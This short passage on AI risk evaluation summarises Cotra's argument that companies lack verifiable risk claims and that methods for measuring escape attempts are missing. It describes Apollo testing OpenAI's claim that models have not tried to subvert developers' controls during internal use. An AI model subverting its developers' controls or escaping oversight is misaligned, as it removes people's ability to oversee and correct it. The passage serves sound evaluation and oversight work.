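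Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator may therefore have to rely on judgment, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the evidence. Apollo's project at OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing claims stated in advance, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim, but to support it, Apollo would need a broad sample of internal use that OpenAI had not selected.
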